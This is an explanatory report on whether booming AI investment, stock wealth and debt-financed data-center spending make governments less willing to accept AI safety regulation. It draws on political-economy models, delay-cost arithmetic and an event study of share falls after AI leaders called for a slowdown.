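# AI investment booms and governments' willingness to accept safety regulation

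## What is the AI boom, and which rules count as safety regulation?

The AI boom is the steep rise in spending on artificial intelligence, and in the share prices of the companies that supply it, since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of the money goes into data centers, buildings full of the computer chips that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. Over the same period, researchers, legislators and some developers have called for safety regulation, meaning rules to prevent serious harm from AI models, such as required tests before release. Some of these rules would slow development. Much American investment and stock-market wealth now depends on AI, so slower development may reduce shareholders' wealth and the country's economic growth, and governments may hesitate to adopt such rules as a result.

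### The size of the boom

Four American companies do much of the spending: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' reports. That was 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026, up from about $640 billion in their combined January forecasts, and Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

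A wider measure counts investment by every company that builds or equips data centers in the United States. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts this at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), a larger share than the telecom and fiber-optic buildout of the late 1990s ever reached. Growth in business investment is now mostly in AI, while other kinds of investment have shrunk. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports the government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, in which investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and housing investment fell.

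Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to overall growth. The U.S. government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because AI investment had been stronger than it first thought (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*). The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh says in an article from Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

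Furman's own estimate is far smaller because it accounts for imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a billion dollars' worth of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by a billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. Furman ran the buildout through the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy and assumed that three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad. On that assumption, the buildout alone had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The stock-market boom roughly doubled the effect, to 0.6%, because people spend more when their shares rise. If the data-center boom ended and the AI share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, according to the same model. That is well short of a recession.

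Furman warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth", but simple accounting supports the same conclusion. The economist Menzie Chinn found, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Slok's figure measures a rate of growth and Furman's measures a level of output, so the gap between them is narrower than it looks. The smaller estimates seem better founded. But officials may not believe them, and a minister who thinks that only data centers are preventing a recession has more reason to fear a safety rule than one who accepts Furman's estimate.

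The use of AI has not yet raised output much either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff with most of its analysis from June, found rapid adoption and fast-growing revenue at AI companies, but only small effects on productivity so far. For now, the boom supports the economy mainly through spending by companies and shareholders.

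The dependence is plainer in the stock market. AI-linked shares are those of chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers, and suppliers of power and equipment whose value depends on AI spending. The category has no agreed definition. Furman uses a narrow one of seven companies, which account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of all US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. These rounded figures imply that the seven grew from around a seventh of the market's total value to around a quarter, and a broader definition would give a higher share. Prices can also move fast. According to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day when it reported disappointing earnings in late October 2026, erasing $500 billion in market value. The fall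 was part of a wider autumn decline in AI-linked shares.

### From cash to debt

Until recently, the big spenders could pay for data centers with the cash their businesses produced, but that has become much harder. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of the four largest spenders (the cash left from their operations after capital spending) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Chittum reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion.

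Borrowing fills the gap. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, predicted this shift and a rapidly growing role for private credit. Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The bulletin judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied about the boom. Fortune (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion in AI infrastructure spending worldwide through 2028, about half of which would need outside funding.

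Estimates of AI-related debt vary with what they include. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Federal Reserve measure, which leaves out some private placements, exceeds $680 billion. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, says this is about five times the 2023 total and adds that the Federal Reserve counts over $3 trillion more in leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt on balance sheets. Fitzgerald notes that Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

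The shift to debt financing changes who could lose money. A company that pays from its own cash can cut back when a new rule delays its products, and its shareholders bear most of the loss, but a company with loans and fixed commitments has to keep paying. Moltzen names pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks among the holders of AI debt. Governments worry about losses at such institutions even when they care little about losses to technology shareholders.

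### Boom or bubble?

An investment boom is a period in which spending on a technology and the prices of the companies tied to it both rise fast, whether or not those prices are justified. In a bubble, prices have risen well above what future profits will justify. Nobody can be certain of a bubble until afterwards, because future profits are unknown. Dean Baker (2026) already writes of "the AI bubble" in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, but many investors clearly disagree, since they have not sold their shares.

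Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, try to make the question testable. They start from a standard division of an asset's price P into two parts:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, meaning the future profits investors can expect, discounted for delay and risk. B is the bubble component, which buyers pay only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. B can persist even when investors are fully rational, provided they expect it to keep growing fast enough to compensate them for the risk. No one can observe F directly, so when a share looks expensive, either the market has overpriced it or the analyst has underestimated F.

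Wang and Chen therefore propose five kinds of evidence, which an analyst would gather separately for each layer of the industry, from chips to applications:

- how far a company's business really depends on AI, as opposed to its marketing;
- how far its price exceeds estimates of F under several scenarios;
- whether its price shows explosive growth, for which statistical tests exist;
- whether publicity, investor mood and new share issues are rising faster than earnings;
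- whether the capital spending can pay for itself.

They write the last of these as a condition on a company's yearly AI revenue:

AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ L + running costs + r × K

L is the number of years the equipment stays useful, K is the capital the company has invested, and r is the yearly cost of that capital. If chips go out of date sooner than expected, L falls, the first cost rises, and revenue that looked sufficient is no longer enough.

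Depending on the results, a layer gets one of four labels. A "buildout" is heavy investment with plausible profits behind it. In a "boom", growth is fast and uncertain, but profits are improving alongside prices. "Bubble risk" means that prices are rising faster than profits, and a "fragile bubble" also has worsening economics and depends on outside financing. Wang and Chen did not run the tests, but they concluded from the evidence available in May 2026 that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". The leading chip and infrastructure companies have strong sales behind them. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter. Wang and Chen have more doubts about private developers of AI models with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects. Their judgment is sensible but provisional,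 and the cash-flow figures from October have since made the payback question more pressing.

The political question arises whether or not prices are sound. If they are, a rule that cuts future AI profits lowers F and destroys real wealth. Wang and Chen list model-safety rules among the things that can shift valuations. If prices instead contain a large B, much of the wealth would have disappeared sooner or later anyway, so the true cost of a safety rule is smaller. But a government may be more afraid to act, since voters could blame it for the crash. Officials can see the wealth and the spending, but they have to decide without knowing which situation they are in.

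### A ladder of safety rules

Proposals for safety regulation run from mild to severe. Most concern frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.

| Rule | What it asks of a developer | Can it keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans, or report serious incidents | No |
| Voluntary testing | Let outsiders examine a model, with the right to refuse | Only if the developer chooses |
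| Required testing | Test for dangerous abilities and share the results | Only if the law sets a pass mark |
| Licensing | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Yes, if the regulator refuses |
| Mandatory wait | Let a fixed time pass between one model and a stronger one | Yes, for that time |
| Pause | Stop training models above a set level | Yes, until the government lifts it |

This order is approximate. A regulator that approves every application within a week burdens developers less than a disclosure law with heavy fines, and a short wait may be less of a burden than a slow licensing process. Some proposals also fall between two levels. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that insurers require regular testing of AI systems as a condition of coverage. No law would require the tests, but a company that needed insurance could hardly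 refuse them.

Wang and Chen's payback condition helps to explain why investors might disregard the mildest of these rules but sell their shares over the strictest. Disclosure and testing add a little to running costs, whereas a wait or a pause delays revenue while the equipment ages and interest falls due. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking gear, which generally last six years. That equipment cost at most $33 billion, and it loses about $1.4 billion of its value every three months whether or not a better model is ready to run on it.

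This overstates the cost of a short wait, because the same machines can keep running existing models. According to Chittum, Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. A long pause would hurt more, since much of the boom's value depends on the expectation that later models will earn far more than present ones. It is unclear whether the mildest rules would hurt the boom or help it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. A testing rule that reassured such customers could raise AI revenue.

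### Rules that look similar

Data-center limits are bans, pauses or conditions on building data centers. Governments usually adopt them over electricity, water or local costs, and the limits do not restrict what a model may do. A developer denied a building permit in one county can still train the same model elsewhere. Nor does a national licensing law for frontier models need to stop any construction. Furman assumes that about 90% of the computers but only about 10% of the construction come from abroad, so a building ban affects local workers and contractors in a way that a testing rule does not.

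People easily confuse limits on data center construction with safety regulation, partly because both are called "AI regulation" and both can involve a "pause". A voter who wants to stop a data center may be worried about electricity bills and have no opinion about dangerous models. Chipmakers' shares may fall after an election because investors fear building bans, which directly cut orders for chips, yet commentators may blame fear of safety laws. In such cases, we can learn little about safety regulation from the vote or the fall in share prices.

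Investor protection is a separate category. Its rules aim to spare investors losses from fraud, hidden debts and misleading accounts, for example by requiring companies to report the leases and guarantees that are now kept off balance sheets. A company could comply with all of these rules and still release a dangerous model. Disclosure rules, however, can serve either investor protection or safety. Trout and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents, as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, already does for cyberattacks. Although this form of rule comes from investor protection, the proposal belongs on the safety ladder to the extent that it aims to help prevent further harm from AI systems.

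### A claim that evidence could refute

The idea that money makes governments timid is vague. A testable version is that, other things equal, a government accepts less safety regulation when AI-linked wealth and investment are higher.

"Accepts" covers what a government enacts and enforces, and whether it blocks rules that others have made. "Less" can mean a lower rung of the ladder, fewer companies covered or weaker penalties. Wealth and investment need separate measures because share prices can drop in a week while construction continues for years under contracts already signed. Data-center limits and investor protection do not count as evidence that a government accepts more or less safety regulation.

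The claim would be doubtful if governments with more at stake in AI adopted rules as strict as those of otherwise similar governments with less at stake, or if a government showed no more interest in safety rules after a lasting fall in AI wealth than before it. A lack of regulation during a boom proves little by itself, because governments are often slow to regulate new technologies even when little money is invested in them.

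"Other things equal" is the hardest condition to meet. Competition with China, a governing party's dislike of regulation and personal lobbying by executives could each produce weak rules regardless of the stock market. AI models have also become much more capable as investment has grown. Greater capability both attracts investors and alarms the public, so a government may tighten its rules during a boom even if the boom makes it less willing to regulate.

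## Why might a boom make governments less willing to regulate?

Political scientists and economists have described several ways a boom could make a government reluctant to regulate. Most of their work is about business in general, banking or climate policy, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

### Dependence on private investment

Structural dependence is a government's reliance on private investment for jobs, growth and tax revenue, which gives investors influence even when they do not lobby. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for this idea in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, a government can forbid a company to do something, but it cannot order the company to build a factory. Because voters punish officials for unemployment, officials have to offer conditions that attract investment. The political science site Good Authority notes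 that limits on political donations would not remove this influence, because it comes from the freedom to decide where to invest. Lindblom objected to treating business as one interest group among many. An environmental group can campaign against a law, but it cannot slow the economy by investing less, as businesses can.

In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom stressed that the economic penalty for regulation is automatic. When a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less and unemployment rises, even if nobody intends to punish the government. Officials learn to expect this and may drop a rule before proposing it, which makes the effect on policy hard to observe.

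The sociologist Fred Block worked out the mechanism in more detail in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (Jacobin, 2020), an essay first published in 1977. Block wrote as a Marxist, but he thought officials protect investment for reasons of their own, rather than because capitalists understand their common interest and direct the state to serve it. A weak economy reduces the taxes officials can collect, the money they can borrow and their public support. Policy affects investment through "business confidence", the sum of many companies' separate judgments about taxes, stability, growth and government interference. When confidence falls, investment falls too. Block thought this amounts to a veto over policy, even though each company may be thinking only of its own profits.

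Officials also have reasons to regulate. Block argued that when the public demands regulation, officials weigh the damage to business confidence against the danger that public anger will threaten their own position, and they know that a larger role for the state would give them more power. They tend to concede some regulation, in the form that offends investors least. For AI, this would mean weak rules more often than no rules. A government under public pressure might require developers to publish safety plans but not to obtain licenses.

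A boom strengthens the veto only if officials think a rule would deter a significant amount of investment. Furman counts $840 billion in yearly data-center investment, so a rule that deterred a tenth of it would remove $84 billion in spending. The loss of American output would be much smaller, but officials act on the loss they expect. *Structural Power in Latin America*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, notes that companies regularly warn that reforms will hurt investment and that policymakers do not always believe them. Lobbying and media campaigns can make previously unworried officials fear a loss of investment.

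### Threats to withhold investment

Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) argue in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* that investors sometimes threaten governments, although Lindblom's and Block's accounts do not require threats. A capital strike is a deliberate refusal to invest, combined with demands for policy changes. Young and colleagues studied the Obama administration, which took office in 2009 amid public anger at banks and with Democrats in control of Congress. Congress passed a financial reform law in 2010 but left out some stronger measures, and officials weakened others when they put the law into effect. These measures included limits on the size of banks and higher capital requirements, which set how much of their own money banks must have to cover losses.

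Young and colleagues attribute much of this outcome to the power of banks and large companies over credit and jobs. The crash itself caused most of the fall in investment in 2008, but businesses could still offer to invest again in return for concessions. Once companies have shown they can bargain this way, a warning about low business confidence may be enough to win concessions.

AI developers seem unlikely to stop building data centers to make a political point, because they are competing to release better models and a company that stopped would lose ground to its rivals. A threat to build elsewhere is more plausible, although its effect would depend on how easily the company could leave.

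Good Authority describes how the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008. The US Treasury wanted every major bank to accept government capital, including healthy ones, because this would give taxpayers a better deal. When the head of Wells Fargo complained, Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson warned that the bank's regulator would declare it short of capital. All the major American banks took the money. British officials wanted HSBC to join a similar plan, but it refused and threatened to go to court. HSBC could risk offending British regulators because it had a large deposit base outside Britain, whereas the American banks depended heavily on the American market.

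By this reasoning, the US government has considerable leverage over American AI developers, since most would find it hard to give up American customers and investors. Lindblom himself thought that business and government depend on each other. A review of *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books credits him with the rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. AI companies need permits, electricity connections and government contracts, all of which officials can withhold. A regional government competing for a single large project is in a weaker position. *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's argument to Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory.

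### Why business often loses

The political scientist David Vogel replied to Lindblom and others in *The Power of Business in America* (1983). The United States enacted as many federal consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous 75 years, and business initiated only a handful of them. Companies also disagreed with one another. When business leaders voted on their position on a labor law reform in the 1970s, General Electric and DuPont were in the minority. But business could still unite when enough companies felt threatened. More than a hundred organizations worked together to defeat a bill that would have allowed unions to picket whole building sites.

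The timing of industry's defeats over regulation is evidence against the idea that booms make governments less willing to regulate. A Kirkus review of Vogel's 1989 book *Fluctuating Fortunes* places industry's greatest political vulnerability in the presidency of Richard Nixon, which began in 1969. In that era, activists pushed Congress into passing major laws on clean air, clean water and safety at work. Business regained influence during the stagnation after the 1973 oil embargo. Voters probably worry more about pollution when they take prosperity for granted, and listen more to employers when they fear for their jobs. *The new political science of corporate power* (Vogel, 1987) describes a school of thought in which the power of business varies in this way, with public opinion and the performance of the economy.

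Business's political defeats do not coincide exactly with prosperity. Vogel's 1983 article puts the low point of business influence in the recession of 1974–75, just after the oil embargo and Nixon's resignation. Block expected the investors' veto to fail in major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. In a depression there is little investment left to lose, and voters demand action. These observations suggest that governments are most cautious about regulating when the economy is weak enough to worry them but there is still investment worth protecting.

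The United States may now be in roughly that position. AI investment is growing fast, while other private investment has shrunk as a share of GDP. In a general boom, other industries could make up for a loss of confidence in one of them. If a government frightened AI investors today, there would be less investment elsewhere to offset the loss. The defeats that business suffered in the 1960s are therefore weaker evidence against structural dependence in this boom than they first appear.

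Block (1986) qualified his earlier argument in *Political Choice and the Multiple "Logics" of Capital*, observing that capitalism had flourished in both social democratic Sweden and authoritarian South Korea. Owners may prefer light regulation, but when they lose a political fight they usually find ways to profit under the new rules. France was one apparent counterexample. Its Socialist government expanded spending in the early 1980s while other major economies were in recession, came under pressure in the currency markets and had to reverse many of its policies. Block still thought that such constraints were mostly political and that governments could alter them with little loss of efficiency. If owners usually adapt, much of the investment they threaten to withdraw will remain. AI developers could probably adapt to a testing rule more easily than to a long pause.

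Business influence is also easy to infer where there is none. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, criticize scholars who infer it simply because the government did what business wanted. If Congress does not adopt licensing for AI, the developers' opposition does not prove that they influenced the decision.

### Politicians who want to look competent

Pro-cyclical regulation loosens during booms and tightens after crashes. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) shows that electoral incentives can amplify this pattern even without lobbying or corruption.

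In their model, a politician sets a limit on how much risk banks may take. Banks invest their own money, K, along with their customers' deposits, and the total comes to 1. They put a share x into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. The risky asset makes a profit in normal times, but in a recession it loses a fraction ζ of its value. Bankers can lose no more than their own money, so they always take as much risk as the law allows. The best limit for society is the largest x at which the banks' own money still covers the loss:

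x* = K ÷ ζ

If K is 10% of the total and the risky asset would lose 20% in a recession, banks should be allowed to put half of their money into it. If it would lose 40%, the best limit is a quarter.

Voters do not know whether the loss is low or high. They estimate the probability that it is high as φ, so a low φ means that they are optimistic about the financial system. A competent politician knows the true size of the loss, while an incompetent one knows no more than voters do. Voters cannot observe competence directly and they vote before any loss occurs, so they have to judge the politician by the limit alone.

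The politician cares about both public welfare and re-election. The chance of re-election is

1/2 + (μ − μ₀) ÷ χ

Here μ is the probability voters assign to the incumbent being competent, and μ₀ is the probability they assign to an untried challenger being competent. The last term, χ, measures polarization, meaning how much voters care about partisan issues compared with competence. If μ₀ is one half and χ is 2, a politician whom voters know to be competent wins 75% of the time, and one whom they know to be incompetent wins 25% of the time. Raising χ to 5 changes these figures to 60% and 40%.

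When voters are optimistic, an incompetent politician shares their view and sets the limit that is best when losses are low, which is 50% in the example. A competent politician who learns that losses really are low would also like to choose 50%, but voters could not then tell the two apart. The competent politician therefore allows banks somewhat more risk than is good for society, just enough that an incompetent one would not copy the choice. The incompetent politician still fears that losses could be high, and so sees more danger in the extra risk than the competent one does.

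After a crash, the same incentive leads to over-regulation. Pessimistic voters expect high losses, and an incompetent politician sets the limit at 25%. A competent politician who knows that losses are high sets it below 25% to stand out.

If voters are very optimistic but a competent politician learns that losses would be high, the politician can choose the right rule, a limit of 25%, and still get credit for it, because an uninformed politician would think that limit far too costly. If voters are closer to undecided, the competent politician goes further than the right rule in whichever direction the facts support.

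This implies that when voters are very confident, competent politicians loosen safety rules too much only if the danger really is small. If the danger is large and voters do not see it, the rules will be too loose only under incompetent politicians, who follow public opinion.

Polarization has two effects in the model. Signalling is possible only if there is enough of it. If competence alone decided elections, an incompetent politician would copy even the most extreme rule, and voters could learn nothing from it. But once signalling is possible, more polarization makes the overshoot smaller. The introduction to the paper states the opposite, but the proofs imply that, when voters are optimistic, the excess risk that a competent politician allows is

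1 ÷ (χ × λ × H)

where λ is the weight that politicians give to public welfare and H is the net harm that an uninformed politician expects from each additional unit of risk. A larger χ makes the result smaller. When voters mostly follow their party, a reputation for competence wins fewer votes, so an incompetent politician has less reason to imitate a competent one. Greater optimism lowers H and enlarges the overshoot. A larger λ shrinks it, and Almasi and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Nordic countries avoided extreme swings in regulation.

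### How well the model fits AI

Almasi and colleagues assume that voters grow optimistic about finance during a boom. In the AI boom, investors are optimistic but most American voters are worried. If φ stands for the public's fear of AI, then φ is high and the model implies strict rules, or even excessively strict ones if the danger is real. Rising share prices would not change this because they are not part of the model.

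A minister might try to show expertise to investors, donors or party leaders by removing more rules than even they expected. The model does not cover this case, because its re-election formula depends on a majority of voters, and investors do not have votes in proportion to their wealth. Voters may also care too little about AI for it to affect their choice of candidate. In the model, this would have the same effect as high polarization, because a reputation for competence on AI would win few votes and politicians would have little reason to overshoot in either direction.

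The model also covers optimism about the economy as a whole. When a recession seems less likely, politicians let banks take more risk, even if the possible loss is unchanged. This makes sense for banks, whose losses in the model come only in recessions, but a dangerous AI system could cause harm in a year of strong growth.

The model also assumes that a competent politician knows exactly how large the loss would be. Nobody knows this about frontier models, and a politician who knows no more than the voters has nothing to signal. The model is a plausible explanation of why booms loosen bank regulation, but it gives little reason to expect the same of AI safety rules unless voters become much more optimistic.

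### The effect of a long calm

Voters who are worried about AI now may worry less after several years without a disaster. In *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation*, Aizenman analyzes an economy in which people are unsure how likely a financial crisis is and revise their estimates over time. Regulation is costly but makes a crisis less likely. During a calm period the danger seems to shrink, and the majority supports less regulation. If the calm lasts long enough, regulation may drop to zero even though some would still be worthwhile.

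The decline is faster when people knew little to begin with. A standard formula for revising estimates, simpler than Aizenman's model, shows why. Suppose that someone starts with an estimated yearly risk p, and that this estimate carries as much weight as n years of evidence. After t years without a crisis, the new estimate is

p × n ÷ (n + t)

A calm decade lowers a 10% estimate of the danger to 5% if the estimate has the weight of 10 years of evidence, but only to about 9% if it has the weight of 100 years. Frontier models are new, so most people's estimates rest on little experience and could fall quickly.

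Such a fall would not be good evidence that AI had become safe. Developers often replace their models, and the fact that a weak model did no harm is little evidence that a much stronger one will be safe. People may understand this and stay worried. They may also see smaller incidents as warnings, and so not think of the period as calm.

Aizenman also found that regulators can undermine support for their own work by preventing crises. If the public cannot see that work, it may take the lack of crises as a sign that the environment is safe. The same could happen with AI if testers quietly found dangerous flaws in models and developers fixed them before release. Aizenman's remedies include more disclosure and more politically independent regulators.

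When an economy is calm, with or without a boom, the danger can seem to shrink and a safety rule can lose support. A boom may also make the rule more expensive by raising the value of whatever it delays, so the rule loses majority support sooner.

### Owners with money already at stake

A company that has not yet built a data center can invest elsewhere if a new rule makes the project unprofitable. Once the data center is built, the company cannot get its money back, so it cannot avoid the loss from a rule that reduces the data center's revenue. A boom therefore creates a growing group of owners and lenders with a financial reason to oppose such rules.

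Colgan, Green and Hale make a similar argument about climate policy in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021). They describe it as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. They assume that owners of more valuable assets have more power, because they can spend more on lobbying and because policymakers hesitate to harm important assets even if the owners do nothing. They cite an estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. Both sides have a reason to fight over early decisions, because a policy that reduces an asset's value also weakens its defenders, while delay strengthens them.

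Owners are most protective of assets they cannot sell or convert without a large loss. HSBC's influence in 2008 came from almost the opposite position, since the bank could do business elsewhere. A government may face both pressures in a construction boom, because companies that own data centers have revenue to protect and companies planning new ones can threaten to build in another country.

Most data centers are easier to convert than oil fields, since the same machines can run older models or other software. Servers also last only about six years, so the group of data center owners will shrink unless companies keep investing. Debt, however, makes owners less flexible.

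Rules can have wealthy defenders too. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets urged the governments of the G20, a group of large economies, to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement, because they thought limiting climate change would protect their investments. Insurers, banks and other companies vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks could support AI safety rules for the same reason. Companies also sometimes endorse a rule that would hurt their competitors more than them. However, climate policy is not a very encouraging example. In the book *Existential Politics*, Green judges that owners of green assets are still fewer and weaker than owners of fossil fuels.

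It is also hard to organize support for safety rules, because their costs fall on a few companies while their benefits are spread across the public. Colgan and colleagues draw on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that such rules usually need an organizer, such as a campaign group, to mobilize the many people who would benefit. But the value of threatened assets does not alone determine how willing a government is to regulate. Norway is rich in oil yet relatively favorable to climate policy, partly for cultural reasons and partly because it has moved much of its oil wealth into a more flexible investment fund.

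### When would a government accept a rule?

The arguments about dependence, calm periods and threatened assets fit into a simple inequality. A government accepts a safety rule when the votes it expects to gain from the rule exceed the votes it expects to lose:

S > b × (w × W + i × I)

- S is the number of votes the government gains from safety benefits that people credit to the rule before the next election.
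- W is the total value of AI-linked shares, and I is yearly investment in AI.
- w is the fraction of W that the rule would destroy, and i is the fraction of I that it would deter.
- b is the number of votes the government loses for each dollar of these losses.

These are all officials' expectations, which may be wrong. The inequality also treats a dollar of lost wealth and a dollar of lost investment as equally damaging, although voters may care more about investment because it provides jobs.

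A boom raises W and I, so if nothing else changes, the same rule loses the government more votes. Indebted owners may also raise b by drawing attention to their losses, while public dislike of AI companies would lower it.

S depends on how much harm people think the rule has prevented, which the boom does not directly change. S is often small, because people rarely notice a disaster that did not happen, and much of the benefit may come after the next election. A long period without disasters reduces S further. More capable and frightening AI models could raise S, but higher share prices alone would not.

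In a made-up example, AI-linked shares are worth 100 units before the boom and 300 afterwards, roughly the change in the seven companies that Furman tracks. Assume that b is 1 and S is 4, and leave out investment. A strict rule that lowers share values by 2% loses the government 2 votes before the boom and 6 afterwards, so the government accepts it before but not after. A disclosure rule that lowers values by 0.1% loses only 0.3 votes after the boom, so the government accepts it in both cases. If investors ignore a rule and companies keep building, w and i are zero and the size of the boom makes no difference.

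## Do AI share prices fall when restraint becomes more likely?

A government deciding on a safety rule has to guess what fraction of AI-linked share value the rule would destroy, which is the term w in the inequality above. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a rule that only causes delay. A second estimate comes from how share prices moved on days when investors suddenly had reason to expect restraint, but other news usually arrives on the same days.

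### What a delay costs shareholders

A share's fundamental value depends on when the profits arrive. At a yearly discount rate r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, where e is about 2.718. If a rule pushes back every future profit by t years and changes nothing else, each of those dollars loses the same fraction of its value, and so does the company:

value after the delay = value before × e^(−rt)

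At a discount rate of 10%, a 90-day wait reduces the company's value by 2.4%, and a one-year pause reduces it by 9.5%.

Converting these percentages into dollars requires an estimate of total AI-linked value. One starting point is the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. The index fell 6.4% on November 5, 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the loss at roughly $2.3 trillion, so the companies in the index had been worth about $36 trillion the day before. Some of them have little to do with AI, and the index leaves out AI suppliers listed elsewhere. The table below assumes that AI-linked value is half of that total, $18 trillion.

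| Delay to all profits | Value lost at a 10% discount rate | Loss on $18 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.8% | $150 billion |
| 90 days | 2.4% | $440 billion |
| 1 year | 9.5% | $1.7 trillion |
| 3 years | 25.9% | $4.7 trillion |

Investors may demand more than 10% a year from companies this risky. At 15%, the 90-day wait lowers the companies' value by 3.6% and the one-year pause lowers it by 13.9%.

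These figures are too high for most large companies, because their existing models keep earning money during a delay. If only half of a company's value depends on unreleased models, the loss is half as large. The figures are too low for companies deep in debt. Suppose a company that rents out AI computers expects revenue worth 100 today and owes loan and lease payments worth 70, so its shares are worth 30. A one-year delay cuts the value of the revenue to 90.5 but leaves the payments at 70, so the shares fall to 20.5, a loss of almost a third.

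The formula also covers only a single delay. If a law required a 90-day wait before every new model, the waits would add up, so the fifth model would arrive 450 days late and its profits would be worth 11.6% less.

The formula also leaves out profits that are lost rather than delayed. Developers who train fewer models need fewer chips, and a chipmaker may never get those orders back. A rival in a country without the rule could also take customers during the delay.

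But the formula leaves out any disaster the rule prevents. If a 90-day wait removed a 5% chance of an accident that would halve the value of AI-linked shares, shareholders would gain 2.5% from the added safety, slightly more than they would lose from the delay.

### How an event study works

News usually makes a rule more or less likely rather than certain, so share prices should move by roughly the change in probability multiplied by the loss the rule would cause. If a one-year pause would cut the price of AI-linked shares by 9.5%, and investors raise their estimate of its chance from 5% to 15%, the shares should fall by about 1%. A small fall can therefore mean either that investors think the rule is harmless or that they think it is unlikely.

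An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's return with the return expected without the news. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* describes the usual steps, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard formula for the difference, which economists call the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day, and M is the return of the whole market. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average daily drift. The analyst estimates both from about a year of trading that ends shortly before the event. A share with a β of 1.5 and no drift should fall 3% on a day when the market falls 2%. If it falls 5%, its abnormal return is −2%. The analyst adds up the abnormal returns over the few days around the event, averages them across companies, and checks whether the result is larger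 than ordinary daily noise would produce.

The method works well when a surprise affects a few companies on a quiet day, which seldom happens with AI policy. Investors can follow a bill for months before a vote, and AI companies now make up so much of the American market that bad news for them also lowers M. Subtracting the market's fall then removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

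### September 14, 2026

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed. Stock markets were closed, so investors could not respond until Monday.

Shares in companies that supply or finance the AI buildout fell on three continents. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 3.3%, its rival AMD 4%, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML 6%, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, 13%, though the Associated Press put SoftBank's loss at 10.7%. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the South Korean memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung closed down more than 6% and 4%.

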